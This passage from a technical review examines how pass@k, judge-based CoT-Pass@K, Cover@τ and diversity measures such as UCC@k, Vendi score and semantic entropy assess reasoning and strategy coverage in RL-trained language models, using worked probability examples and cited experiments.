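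Guessing also succeeds much more often on some problems than on others. On 14 of the AIME 2025 problems, the base model gave right answers but no accepted solution. It was right exactly once on six of these, about what blind guessing would achieve in 1,024 attempts, and 160 times on another.

Yue's hand checks look more favorable to the base model than this. By their under-5% rule, the base model has 17 rarely solved problems in the AIME 2024 counts and an accepted solution on only 7 of them. But the two results are hard to compare because Yue's team used a smaller model, removed the guessable problems and read the solutions themselves.

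On the other three mathematics benchmarks, the trained model gained little or nothing at large k, even with the judge. Wen and colleagues suggest that the base model can already solve most of MATH-500 and AMC23, or that its training data included the problems. They attribute the Minerva result to a mismatch between the benchmark, which contains many physics problems with free-form answers, and the training, which used mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for a gain at large k then comes only from AIME, with 60 problems and one pair of models. A second pair, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and the distilled model it was trained from, showed no clear gap on AIME at large k on either metric.

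### Why training on answers can improve reasoning

RLVR rewards a lucky answer exactly as much as a sound one, but Wen and colleagues argue that it still reduces guessing, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often and so earns more reward on average. Suppose 10% of a policy's solutions are sound, and that sound solutions are right 90% of the time and unsound ones 5%. In a large GRPO group, sound solutions get an average advantage of +2.24 and unsound ones −0.25, so training favors sound reasoning without checking it.

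This works only while some answers are wrong, because when every response in a group is right, all scores are zero and the flaws remain. After 400 steps in their own training run, the policy answered most of its training questions correctly nearly every time, but on the median question the judge accepted only about 70% of the right answers. In a more extreme case from the trained model's AIME counts, 1,010 of 1,024 attempts at one problem reached the right answer, and the judge accepted 48 of those.

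### The judge also gets many chances to be wrong

A stricter answer check doesn't remove the problem at large k. If the judge sometimes accepts flawed reasoning, those mistakes accumulate over attempts just as lucky guesses do.

Suppose a policy can't solve a problem but reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning 5% of the time, and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of those solutions. Each attempt then has a 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 chance of counting as a sound success. Over 1,024 attempts, the policy has a 64% chance of getting credit for the problem. A blind guesser has the same chance under plain pass@k if each guess has a 0.001 chance of being right.

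The judge's errors also inflate the two models' scores by different amounts. If a trained policy reaches the same answer by equally flawed reasoning 50% of the time, the judge has ten times as many chances to accept flawed reasoning as it does with the base model. At k = 100, the trained policy's CoT-Pass@K would be 63%, against 10% for the base model, though neither can solve the problem.

The judge's mistakes may explain the results on one AIME 2025 problem. The trained model gave the right answer 454 times, and the judge accepted 4 of those solutions. The base model gave the right answer 26 times, and the judge accepted none. If all of these solutions were flawed and the judge wrongly accepted 1% of them, we would expect it to accept 4.5 from the trained model and 0.3 from the base model.

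The third row of the table therefore ignores problems with five or fewer accepted solutions. This removes most of the doubtful cases, and the trained model still leads by 20 to 11 and by 16 to 8. A false-acceptance rate of 5% would put three more of its AIME 2024 problems in doubt, but it would still lead by 17 to 11 without them, so the gap doesn't depend on a few false acceptances.

Voting among three verdicts helps less than it would if the verdicts were independent, because three readings of the same text by the same model tend to miss the same things. With independent verdicts and a 10% error rate, the judge would wrongly accept a flawed solution 27% of the time under the "any" rule, 2.8% under the majority rule and 0.1% under the "all" rule. Wen and colleagues also found that judges agreed less about the trained model's solutions than about the base model's, because the trained model's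 errors were subtler. The judge was probably strict about the base model's crude errors. It rejected all 160 right answers on the problem mentioned above, which would happen only 4% of the time if it accepted 2% of flawed solutions.

The judge may have been too strict. Its instructions were to treat missing steps as errors, and the base model's solutions are short, with a median of about 900 tokens, compared with well over 2,000 for the trained model. Some of the base model's rejected solutions could have been correct but terse. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) found the opposite fault in three frontier judges, which all rated reasoning as highly complete even when substantial parts had been removed.

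The most direct challenge comes from *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), which repeated the original protocol on solutions with errors deliberately inserted in either the reasoning or the final answer. Corrupting the reasoning barely changed how often any of the tested judges accepted a solution. The average difference between pass@k and CoT-Pass@K also fell from 19.7 points for an older generation of models to 4.1 for a newer one. When judges overlook corrupted reasoning, this difference shrinks as more answers are right, whether or not the reasoning has improved, so the drop alone can't show whether the newer models reason better. The judge may still catch reasoning as confused as that of Qwen2.5-32B on AIME, where it rejected hundreds of solutions with right answers, but be useless for comparing two strong models.

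In one test, Wen and colleagues measured the value of the reasoning without relying on the judge. They fine-tuned the base model on solutions from different stages of training and measured its pass@1 on AIME. Solutions from the end of training brought its score close to the trained model's, whereas the base model's own solutions helped only a little. Even late solutions that the judge had marked as flawed were useful training material. This supports the view that the trained model's reasoning is better on average, though it can't show whether the base model occasionally produces sound solutions.

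### Code, where guessing is hard

Lucky guesses are much less of a problem with code, because a guessed number can't pass a good set of unit tests. Wen and colleagues ran AceReason-Nemotron-7B and its base, the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on six versions of LiveCodeBench with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed clearly ahead on most versions. Skywork-OR1-7B, trained from the same base, also stayed ahead on the newest version, and at large k its whole lead came from medium and hard problems.

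But the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found in code, with CodeR1-Zero-Qwen2.5-7B and DeepCoder-14B, are just as hard to explain by guessing. Guessing can therefore explain some of the crossover on AIME, but not crossovers in general.

In programming tasks, a wrong program can pass by luck when the unit tests are incomplete. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, reran programs that had passed the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short programming problems, on much larger hidden test suites. Weaker models' passing programs failed the larger suites more often, mostly because of a subset of problems with poor tests. Drawing more samples doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct. On such problems, pass@k at large k will overstate the ability of the weaker model more, and when a base model is compared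 with a trained one, the weaker model is usually the base model.

### Requiring a minimum success rate

*Beyond Pass@k* takes a different approach and leaves the reasoning unread. Its metric, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which the policy's success rate is at least τ. If pᵢ is the success rate on problem i and there are T problems,

G(τ) = (number of problems with pᵢ ≥ τ) / T.

A guesser with a success rate of 1/30 drops out as soon as τ exceeds 0.033, however many samples the evaluator draws. (G-Pass@k also sets a threshold, but on the successes within k attempts.)

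Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ G(τ) dτ.

For a single problem, the proof uses the function 1 − (1 − τ)ᵏ, which is zero at τ = 0 and has the derivative k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. Integrating that derivative from 0 to p therefore gives 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This is the same as integrating from 0 to 1 but counting only the thresholds the problem meets, those with τ ≤ p. Averaging over problems then weights the derivative at each τ by G(τ), the share of problems that meet that threshold.

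At k = 1 every threshold has the same weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight shifts towards thresholds near zero. At k = 128, 72% of the weight lies below τ = 0.01 and 99.9% below τ = 0.05, so pass@128 hardly distinguishes a problem the policy solves 5% of the time from one it always solves.

The identity also means that a policy with a higher Cover@τ at every threshold has a higher pass@k at every k. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose one policy solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The first policy has a higher pass@k at every k above 1, but its Cover@0.8 is 0, while the second policy's is 0.5.

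The experiments in *Beyond Pass@k* started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. For OMEGA, the models were trained on five kinds of problem and tested on versions that differed from the training data. For Reasoning Gym, they were trained on simple equations and polynomial multiplication and tested on integration. Scores are percentages.

| | OMEGA: pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 | Reasoning Gym: pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
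|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 | 49.7 | 55.7 | 39.7 |
| GRPO | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 | 59.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| PPO | 18.4 | 22.7 | 13.7 | 57.9 | 60.0 | 55.7 |
| KL-Cov | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 | 58.6 | 62.0 | 56.3 |

KL-Cov, which restrains updates on the tokens most responsible for falling entropy, came first on every OMEGA measure. On Reasoning Gym, GRPO solved the most problems when a problem counted as solved if at least a fifth of attempts succeeded, but KL-Cov solved the most when the threshold was four fifths, a difference that is mostly invisible in pass@1.

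On the unfamiliar version of the OMEGA probability task, the base model was well ahead of the trained models on pass@k at large k, and also on Cover@τ for thresholds below 0.01. Its Cover@τ score had dropped sharply by τ = 0.025. *Beyond Pass@k* takes this as a sign that the base model's reach was much more limited than pass@k implied.

### What a threshold throws away

A policy that rarely solves a problem may still be doing much better than guessing. To exclude blind guessing, τ only needs to be somewhat above the guessing rate, which is 0.25 for a four-way choice and 0.001 for AIME. On AIME, a threshold of 0.2 therefore discards problems that the policy solves at up to 200 times the guessing rate.

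A high success rate doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either, because Cover@τ measures only whether answers are correct, a limitation that *Beyond Pass@k* acknowledges. Cover@0.8 would credit the trained model for the problem it got right 1,010 times, although the judge accepted only 48 solutions. It would give no credit for an AIME 2025 problem that the same model got right only 4 times, although the judge accepted all 4 solutions.

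For measuring exploration this is a serious cost, because the rare successes are what further training could build on. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* defines a class of boundary problems, which the base model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving within 256. That corresponds to success rates between about 0.2% and 10%, and the paper argues that RLVR's losses are concentrated there. Cover@0.2 counts all of these problems as unsolved before training begins. If training reduced the success rate on one of them from 5% to zero, pass@128 for that problem would fall from 99.9% to nothing, and Cover@0.2 would not change. (The paper identifies successes by their final answers, so some of the rare solutions it wants to protect may themselves be lucky.)

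Sound solutions that a base model rarely finds can become common after training. On one AIME 2025 problem, the base model was right in 6 of 1,024 attempts (0.6%), and the judge accepted all 6 solutions. After training, the model was right in all 1,024 attempts, and the judge accepted 1,020 of the solutions.

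## Can pass@k detect the loss of alternative strategies?

Pass@k can't detect the loss of alternative strategies on a single problem, because it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the total probability of a correct attempt, whichever strategy produces it.

Suppose policy A solves a problem by three strategies, with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and policy B solves it by one strategy with probability 0.5. Both have a success rate of 0.5, so their pass@k is identical at every k, although A finds about twice as many strategies as B in eight attempts.

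| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 8 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k, policy A | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| pass@k, policy B | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Strategies found on average, policy A | 0.50 | 0.89 | 2.08 | 2.93 |
| Strategies found on average, policy B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Drawing more samples doesn't help pass@k detect the loss of strategies, because the estimator uses only the number of correct samples. A larger batch only makes the estimate more precise. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) separates the success rate from each correct solution's share of it. Policy A's shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and policy B's single share is 1. The formula for pass@k includes the success rate but none of the shares.

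Pass@k can improve even as strategies disappear, as in the √(ab) example, where one trained policy almost never used the geometric route. Rath and colleagues make the same argument and extend it to wrong answers, since moving probability from one wrong answer to another also leaves pass@k unchanged. They mention UCC@k, which groups correct solutions by similarity, as a metric that includes the information about strategies that pass@k omits.

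Researchers still use pass@k curves as evidence about strategies. *GEOALIGN* (2026) proposes a training method that penalizes outliers among the sampled responses, which might suppress unusual but valid solutions. Its pass@k curves on three mathematics competitions rose at least as steeply as GRPO's, and the paper cites this as confirmation that "solution diversity is preserved". *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) trains models with hints at difficult steps and then withdraws the hints. These models had higher pass@k at every k than the base models and models trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the paper concludes that they had developed diverse reasoning strategies. However, a policy that became more reliable at its one strategy would also have a higher curve at every k. The trained models' lead was largest at small k and narrowed as k grew, which fits greater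 reliability at least as well as new strategies.

### Equal coverage, fewer strategies

*EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) tested whether pass@k misses lost strategies in practice. The task was to write SQL database queries, and a question often has several correct ones. For example, one query might join two tables, while another looks up the same rows through a subquery. A program parsed each query and assigned it a strategy based on its structure, ignoring superficial differences such as the short names given to tables.

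They trained Qwen3.5-4B-Base on 5,000 questions from the BIRD dataset with several methods and drew 128 samples for each test question. Two of the methods combine GRPO with replay, which also keeps training the model on a stored set of correct solutions from the base model. EliteReplay fills this set by searching for queries of different types, while the simpler version stores ordinary samples. MaxRL, the objective from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, gives more weight to hard questions.

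| Training method | pass@128 | Correct strategies per question in 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| MaxRL | 73.7% | 6.2 |
| GRPO with replay of ordinary samples | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| EliteReplay | 74.8% | 9.1 |

MaxRL, GRPO and two other methods each kept only 34% to 39% of the base model's correct strategies, compared with 62% for EliteReplay. For GRPO and the two other methods, pass@128 fell from the base model's 73.6% to between 68% and 69%, which was some sign of the loss, but for MaxRL it did not fall at all.

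The retention figures exaggerate the loss somewhat. A strategy with a probability of 1 in 128 has only a 63% chance of appearing in a second batch of 128 samples, so even an untrained copy of the base model would seem to have lost some rare strategies. This sampling effect can't explain the difference between MaxRL and EliteReplay, because the same test applied to both.

d'Aliberti and colleagues found a more extreme case in a model with no coverage left to gain. They built puzzles with several valid solutions and a verifier that identifies which one a model has found. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, attempted 128 graph-coloring problems eight times each and got all 1,024 attempts right. Its pass@8 was therefore 100%, but eight attempts produced only 1.16 different colorings on average. (In this task the alternatives are different answers, which isn't quite the same as different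 methods of finding one answer.)

Their training experiments support this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning algorithms on five kinds of puzzle. In 14 of the 15 combinations, two correct solutions to the same problem became less likely to differ. On a Python task, the model solved 73 of 128 problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

### The same pass@32, different outputs

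Rath and colleagues compared pass@k with simpler measures of variety that don't require a definition of strategy. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 GSM8K problems that it had solved in one to seven of eight attempts.

The researchers trained one group of models with GRPO. For the others, they sampled eight responses to each problem from the model and fine-tuned it to imitate the shortest correct one. A variant of this fine-tuning added a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They ran each method with three random seeds and tested the trained models on 100 held-out problems, with 32 samples per problem.

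| | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with penalty | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in token entropy | +0.028 | +0.032 | −0.055 |
| Change in answer entropy | +0.091 | +0.082 | −0.164 |
| Change in unique answers per problem | +0.56 | +0.52 | −1.30 |
| Trigram variety in correct solutions | 0.512 | 0.509 | 0.436 |
| pass@1 | 0.571 | 0.574 | 0.634 |
| pass@8 | 0.910 | 0.908 | 0.914 |
| pass@32 | 0.972 | 0.967 | 0.969 |

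The first three measures rose in every fine-tuning run and fell in every GRPO run. Pass@8 and pass@32 did not differ reliably between the methods. Pass@1 was reliably higher for GRPO, whose correct solutions were the least varied.

Much of the change in unique answers and answer entropy reflects accuracy. A GSM8K problem has one right answer, so a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to produce different answers. When Rath and colleagues looked only at wrong answers, taking four per problem, a small difference remained. The share of unique values was 0.873 for GRPO and 0.898 and 0.892 for the two kinds of fine-tuning.

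Trigram variety is better evidence because it uses only correct solutions. Rath and colleagues pooled all the correct solutions to a problem and divided the number of different three-word sequences by the total number. GRPO's score was about 15% lower. Its solutions were also longer, and longer texts repeat more sequences. But when every solution was cut to at most 157 words, GRPO's score was still 14% lower.

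The number of solutions pooled also affects the score. At these success rates, GRPO has about 20 correct solutions per problem, compared with 18 for fine-tuning. If the two extra solutions contained no new sequences, they would lower the score by about 10%. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The trigram scores come from only two seeds per method because a logging error destroyed the raw samples from a third.

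A larger problem is that trigrams measure wording rather than strategy. Ten versions of one algebraic argument can contain many different three-word sequences, while an algebraic and a geometric solution may share most of their stock phrases. The experiment shows that pass@32 did not detect a difference in wording, but we can't tell from the trigrams whether the models also differed in strategy.

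It also doesn't show that the methods had equal coverage. In the two seeds with intact samples, GRPO led by 0.005 to 0.020 at k = 8 and k = 32, but Rath and colleagues estimate that the test could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.02 to 0.03. After 32 attempts, every method left only about three problems in 100 unsolved. The test could easily have missed a real difference of one or two problems.

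To avoid this ceiling, they tested the models on 100 of the hardest problems in MATH-500, with 16 samples per problem. Pass@1 was only 0.20 to 0.23, and pass@16 stayed below 0.67. GRPO was reliably ahead of fine-tuning at k = 1 and k = 2 but not from k = 4 on, so saturation can't be the whole explanation.

On these hard problems, the starting model scored higher than every trained model at every k. Fine-tuning reliably lowered the score by 3 to 3.5 percentage points at k = 1, 2 and 4. GRPO scored 0.7 points lower than the starting model at k = 1 and 3.7 points lower at k = 16, but neither difference was statistically reliable. GRPO therefore outscored fine-tuning because its scores fell less, not because it improved on the starting model. On GSM8K, however, GRPO did improve pass@1, by about 5 points.

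Relying on the variety measures instead can be misleading. The fine-tuned models' token entropy, answer entropy and number of unique answers all rose on GSM8K, but they solved fewer of the hard problems than the model they started from.

### Does GRPO raise or lower entropy?

GRPO lowered token entropy in Rath's experiment, but Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*. They trained models on competition mathematics with GRPO and with self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the token probabilities of a copy of itself that has a correct solution in its prompt.

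| Average token entropy | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B, thinking mode off |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.378 | 0.100 |
| After GRPO | 0.401 | 0.291 |
| After self-distillation | 0.248 | 0.099 |

Part of the increase in token entropy under GRPO probably comes from the model expressing doubt more often. Kim and colleagues found that words such as "wait" and "maybe" appear where the next token is especially uncertain, with an average entropy of 1.34, about 3.5 times the overall average. A language model judge counted 21.4 expressions of uncertainty per response before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after self-distillation. More frequent expressions of doubt can raise a policy's token entropy even if it uses no more strategies than before.

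*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) compares GRPO with self-distillation. Self-distillation had lower token entropy than GRPO on a path-finding task but higher token entropy on science questions. Because the paper doesn't compare GRPO with the starting model, its results don't show whether GRPO itself raises or lowers entropy.

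On those science questions, self-distillation had higher token entropy than GRPO but lower pass@16, averaging 78.7% against GRPO's 83.6% for Qwen3-8B. Some of GRPO's advantage may have come from more varied guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice. On the path-finding task, adding a reward for variety to GRPO made the model use more kinds of route, but its token entropy was almost the same as plain GRPO's.

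Differences in training settings may explain some of the disagreement. GRPO usually clips its updates to limit how much they change a token's probability, and the upper and lower limits can differ. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy and clipping at the lower limit raises it.

Kim and colleagues set the upper clipping limit to 0.28, looser than the 0.2 that Rath and colleagues used, and made several updates on each batch of samples. The looser limit could have helped entropy rise. Rath and colleagues made only one update per batch, so the policy hadn't changed since it drew the samples, and clipping had no effect. Clipping therefore probably didn't cause the fall they observed. The experiments also differ in model size, starting model and problem difficulty, and neither varied these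 factors separately.

Even if we knew whether token entropy rises or falls, we still wouldn't know what happens to strategies. Wu and colleagues had already found that token entropy rose in some RLVR models and fell in others, while answer entropy fell in all of them.

### When a lost strategy becomes an unsolved problem

The structural argument applies to a single problem, but a benchmark contains many. If a strategy is the only one that works on some of them, losing it lowers the benchmark's pass@k, as in the two-method example.

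Suppose all three of policy A's strategies work on 95% of the problems in a test set, but only the third works on the other 5%. Policy A still uses the third strategy with probability 0.1, and policy B never uses it.

| | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.480 | 0.975 | 0.998 |
| Policy B | 0.475 | 0.946 | 0.950 |

The policies score almost the same at k = 1 but nearly 5 points apart at k = 32. If only 1% of the problems needed the third strategy, the gap at k = 32 would be about 1 point, or a single problem in a test set of 100. Rath's experiment could not have reliably detected a gap that small.

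Nicolicioiu and colleagues built a test in which the missing strategies matter much more. In their path-finding task, several chains of named nodes lead away from a starting point, and the nodes in each chain belong to one category, such as birds or fruit. Two chains end at the target and two at decoys, so a model can solve the problem by more than one route. During training, some routes to the target were shorter than others, so a model could do well by learning only the easy ones.

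They trained Qwen3-1.7B with self-distillation, with GRPO, and with GRPO plus the reward for variety. They then sampled 64 paths for each graph and counted the categories that appeared. Self-distillation produced the fewest categories, although its pass@1 on ordinary test graphs was good.

The harder test graphs had a missing connection on the way to one of the two targets, so fewer routes worked. The self-distilled model failed on them almost completely, even with repeated attempts. This fits with it having learned only the easy routes, though it may also have been worse at noticing the missing connection. The comparison is between training methods, so it doesn't show how many routes the starting model would have used.

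d'Aliberti and colleagues tested the value of alternatives more directly by changing a problem after the model had answered it. They took eight generated answers, removed an option such as an ingredient from a meal plan or a color from a graph, and checked whether any of the answers still worked. Models trained with replay of different correct solutions were more likely to have a valid answer left on all five kinds of puzzle. They had also tended to have higher pass@8 on the original problems, so greater variety may not explain the whole advantage.

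Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) defend a more limited use of pass@k in *SPS*. They define exploration as expanding the set of problems a model can solve, and pass@128 is a reasonable measure of that. In an appendix, they call pass@k "only an indirect proxy" for exploration and argue that a policy with more varied outputs is generally more likely to find a correct path within a fixed number of attempts. They therefore also measured how similar the sampled reasoning was, with lower scores meaning more variety. The score was 88.34 for the base model, 88.18 after GRPO and 86.82 after SPS, their own method.

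Adding a second measure is sensible, but the similarity scores don't match the pass@128 results. For the smaller of the paper's two main models, GRPO had a lower pass@128 than the base model in 11 of 15 comparisons. If the similarity scores describe that model, GRPO reduced coverage without making the reasoning more similar. The scores have no stated margin of error, so the difference of 0.16 between the base model and GRPO may be due to chance.

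Pass@k is a useful proxy for strategy coverage when the strategies at risk solve different test problems, enough problems depend on them, and k is large enough for the base model to find them. It fails when several strategies solve the same problems, because it can stay level after some of them are lost. This overlap is common in mathematics and code, where the verifier accepts any method that gives a correct result. A drop at large k is a reason to look for lost strategies, but pass@k can also fall because the policy makes more mistakes with the strategies it keeps.

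The choice of test problems can make pass@k much more sensitive to lost strategies. Moussa and colleagues used database questions with two valid readings, such as a request for the average earnings of all poker players when the database contains both individual earnings and a precomputed average. Within 128 attempts, the base model produced correct queries for both readings on 37.0% of questions, while the GRPO-trained model did so on only 4.2%. Pass@k might not show this loss at all if either query counts as correct, but it would if each reading were scored as a separate problem.

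## How can distinct strategies be counted directly?

Pass@k turns into a count of strategies if every strategy gets its own term. Let q_s be the probability that one attempt solves the problem by strategy s. That strategy appears at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − q_s)ᵏ, and adding these probabilities over all strategies gives the expected number of distinct strategies:

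Σ [1 − (1 − q_s)ᵏ].

Each attempt counts toward only one strategy, so the strategies' appearances aren't independent, but the expected value of a sum is still the sum of the expected values.

Policies A and B from the previous section had the same pass@k at every k, but they differ in the expected number of distinct strategies found. At k = 8, this number is 0.942 + 0.570 + 0.570 = 2.08 for A, whose three strategies have probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and 0.996 for B, which has only one strategy. Subtracting pass@8, which is 0.996 for both, gives the expected number of strategies beyond the first, which is 1.09 for A and 0 for B.

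To estimate the count from n samples, let n_s be the number of correct samples that use strategy s, and compute

Σ [1 − C(n − n_s, k) / C(n, k)].

Each term is the ordinary pass@k estimator with success defined as "solved it by strategy s", so the sum is unbiased whenever k is at most n. A strategy that never appears has n_s = 0 and adds nothing, so the evaluator doesn't need a list of possible strategies beforehand. For example, if 16 attempts consist of five algebraic solutions, two geometric ones, one that uses calculus and eight failures, the terms at k = 8 are 0.987, 0.767 and 0.5, which sum to 2.25.

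Ecologists call this calculation rarefaction. Hurlbert gave the formula in 1971 to compare the number of species in samples of different sizes. Ecologists can usually rely on an agreed list of species, but no such list exists for strategies.

### UCC@k

Lee, Lyou and colleagues (2026), in *QUATRO*, use the same estimator under the name Unique Correct Count, or UCC@k. They draw 256 outputs per problem, keep the correct ones and sort them into clusters of similar texts. If cluster j contains s_j outputs, then

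UCC@k = Σ [1 − C(n − s_j, k) / C(n, k)],

summed over the clusters. This is the formula above with clusters in place of strategies, so what UCC@k measures depends entirely on how the clusters form.

The clustering uses TF-IDF cosine similarity, which turns each text into a list of word counts, gives less weight to words that occur in many of the texts, and compares the lists. Lee and colleagues describe three alternatives, which also compare wording. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Jaccard similarity is the share of words the two texts have in common, regardless of order. Edit similarity depends on how many single-character changes would turn one text into the other.

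They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with several algorithms, including QUATRO, their own, which limits how far an update can move the policy on each problem. The average UCC@k on MATH-500 was:

| | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4.0 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 16.2 |
| GSPO | 5.2 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 26.7 |
| GPG | 10.8 | 20.4 | 38.7 | 73.3 |
| QUATRO | 13.2 | 25.7 | 50.0 | 97.2 |

Lee and colleagues interpret the higher counts as more valid reasoning paths. But 97 strategies for a typical MATH-500 problem is not believable. Yang and colleagues found an average of 2.71 strategies per problem in human solutions to harder competition problems.

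The shape of the curve also suggests that the clusters mostly reflect differences in wording. A cluster with one member contributes exactly k/n to the count, so its contribution doubles when k doubles, while a large cluster contributes about 1 at every k in the table. QUATRO's count almost doubles at each step, and its averages are consistent with each problem having about one large cluster and 96 single-member clusters.

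UCC@k still detects a difference that pass@k misses. GPG's count at k = 256 is more than four times GRPO's, but their pass@256 scores on MATH-500 are nearly identical, at 90.4% for GPG and 90.0% for GRPO. GPG therefore words its correct solutions with much more variety but doesn't solve noticeably more problems.

QUATRO had the highest count on most of the six benchmarks, but GPG beat it on AIME 2025 at every k in the paper. QUATRO's printed counts for OlympiadBench are 15.80 at k = 32 and 11.32 at k = 64, which can't both be right, because extra attempts never reduce the expected count. The 15.80 is probably a misprint for 5.80.

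### Other measures of variety

Counting unique final answers takes the least work. It works for tasks with many valid answers, such as graph coloring, but on a problem with one right answer, the count among correct outputs is always 1.

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of n-word sequences. Rath and colleagues used the trigram version, where n is 3. Pooling two identical solutions doubles the total without adding any new sequences, so the score halves even though the policy hasn't changed.

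Self-BLEU measures how many of each output's short word sequences also occur in the other outputs, then averages the results, so a high score means little variety. The score also rises with the number of outputs, because each added output gives the others more text to match. Renaming the variables in a proof lowers self-BLEU without changing the argument.

Embedding measures are meant to compare meaning rather than words. An encoder, a neural network trained for this purpose, turns each output into a vector, and the evaluator averages the similarity between pairs of vectors. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* that pairwise distances can stay large when the outputs fall into a few repetitive clusters. For example, if eight outputs form two clusters of four, with a similarity of 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters, the average similarity over all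 pairs is 0.43. Eight outputs that all differ from one another, with a similarity of 0.43 for every pair, have the same average.

The Vendi score distinguishes these cases. It divides the matrix of similarities by the number of outputs and takes the exponential of the entropy of the resulting eigenvalues. The score behaves like an effective number of different outputs, and is 2.0 for the two clusters and 5.3 for the eight different outputs. However, it gives little weight to rare strategies. If 99% of correct outputs use one strategy and 1% use an unrelated one, even a perfect encoder gives a Vendi score of only about 1.06, though that 1% may matter most in a study of exploration. Similarities from real encoders also depend on topic and phrasing, and all solutions to the same problem share a topic.

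Semantic entropy groups outputs by meaning and computes entropy over the groups. In the original version, two outputs belong together if each entails the other. This suits short factual answers better than long solutions, which rarely entail each other in full. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) therefore uses a looser version, with a language model judging whether two outputs are similar. X may match Y and Y may match Z even though X doesn't match Z, so the method puts any outputs connected by a chain of matches in the same group.

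A single wrong match can then merge two groups. With two strategies and ten outputs for each, there are 100 pairs that the judge should keep apart. If each pair has an independent 2% chance of being wrongly matched, there is an 87% chance that at least one will be, and the method will report one strategy instead of two.

### Grouping by a language model

A more direct approach is to show a language model all the solutions and ask it to sort them by strategy. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) sample four solutions per problem from each of 13 models and keep the correct ones. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B summarizes the technique in each solution, then sorts all the summaries for a problem into groups, with instructions to ignore small differences in style, notation and calculation. A model's diversity on a problem is the entropy of its solutions over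 these groups.

To check the grouping, Petrov and colleagues had the model regroup random subsets of the solutions from scratch and compared the results with the original grouping. They used the Rand index, which is the share of solution pairs that both groupings put together or both keep apart.

| What the grouping model reads | Human solutions | Human and model solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Short summaries | 87.8% | 88.6% |
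| Full solutions | 82.3% | 79.4% |
| Keywords | 79.1% | 80.0% |

These figures measure how consistent the method is with itself, not whether mathematicians would agree with its groupings. A method that put every solution in one group would score 100%, but Petrov and colleagues inspected the groups and ruled this out.

An index of 88% is also weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because when there are many groups, two groupings can agree on most pairs just by putting the two solutions in different groups. If two unrelated groupings each assign solutions at random to three equally likely groups, they agree on about 56% of pairs. With fifteen groups, they agree on about 88%.

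The Rand index can also stay high when the count is badly wrong. If one grouping puts all 20 solutions together and another moves one solution into its own group, the two agree on 90% of pairs, but the number of strategies doubles from one to two.

The adjusted Rand index corrects for chance, so unrelated groupings score about 0 and identical ones score 1. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) reports an average of 0.72 between groupings by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 123 competition problems. Both models sorted the same one- or two-sentence summaries, so the score doesn't reflect errors in the summaries. The paper then applies the distinct-strategy formula to the correct responses among 32 attempts per problem.

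### Correctness, number of outputs and length

Without a correctness filter, a diversity measure rewards varied mistakes. When Petrov and colleagues removed their filter, Step-3.5-Flash, which had solved 34.3% of the problems, rose from seventh to first in diversity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved 93.4%, fell from tenth to last.

Chen, Liang and colleagues saw something similar in training. Their method, GCPO, rewards a group of outputs for the variety among its correct ones. When they let incorrect outputs count too, pass@16 fell from 66.5% to 60.7%, while a language model's rating of the outputs' diversity barely moved, from 2.58 to 2.47. The examples that Lee and colleagues print to illustrate QUATRO's variety also include mistakes. The problem is to count the polynomials of a certain form that have three distinct integer roots. The correct answer is 5, but the three sampled responses give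 6, 3 and 5.

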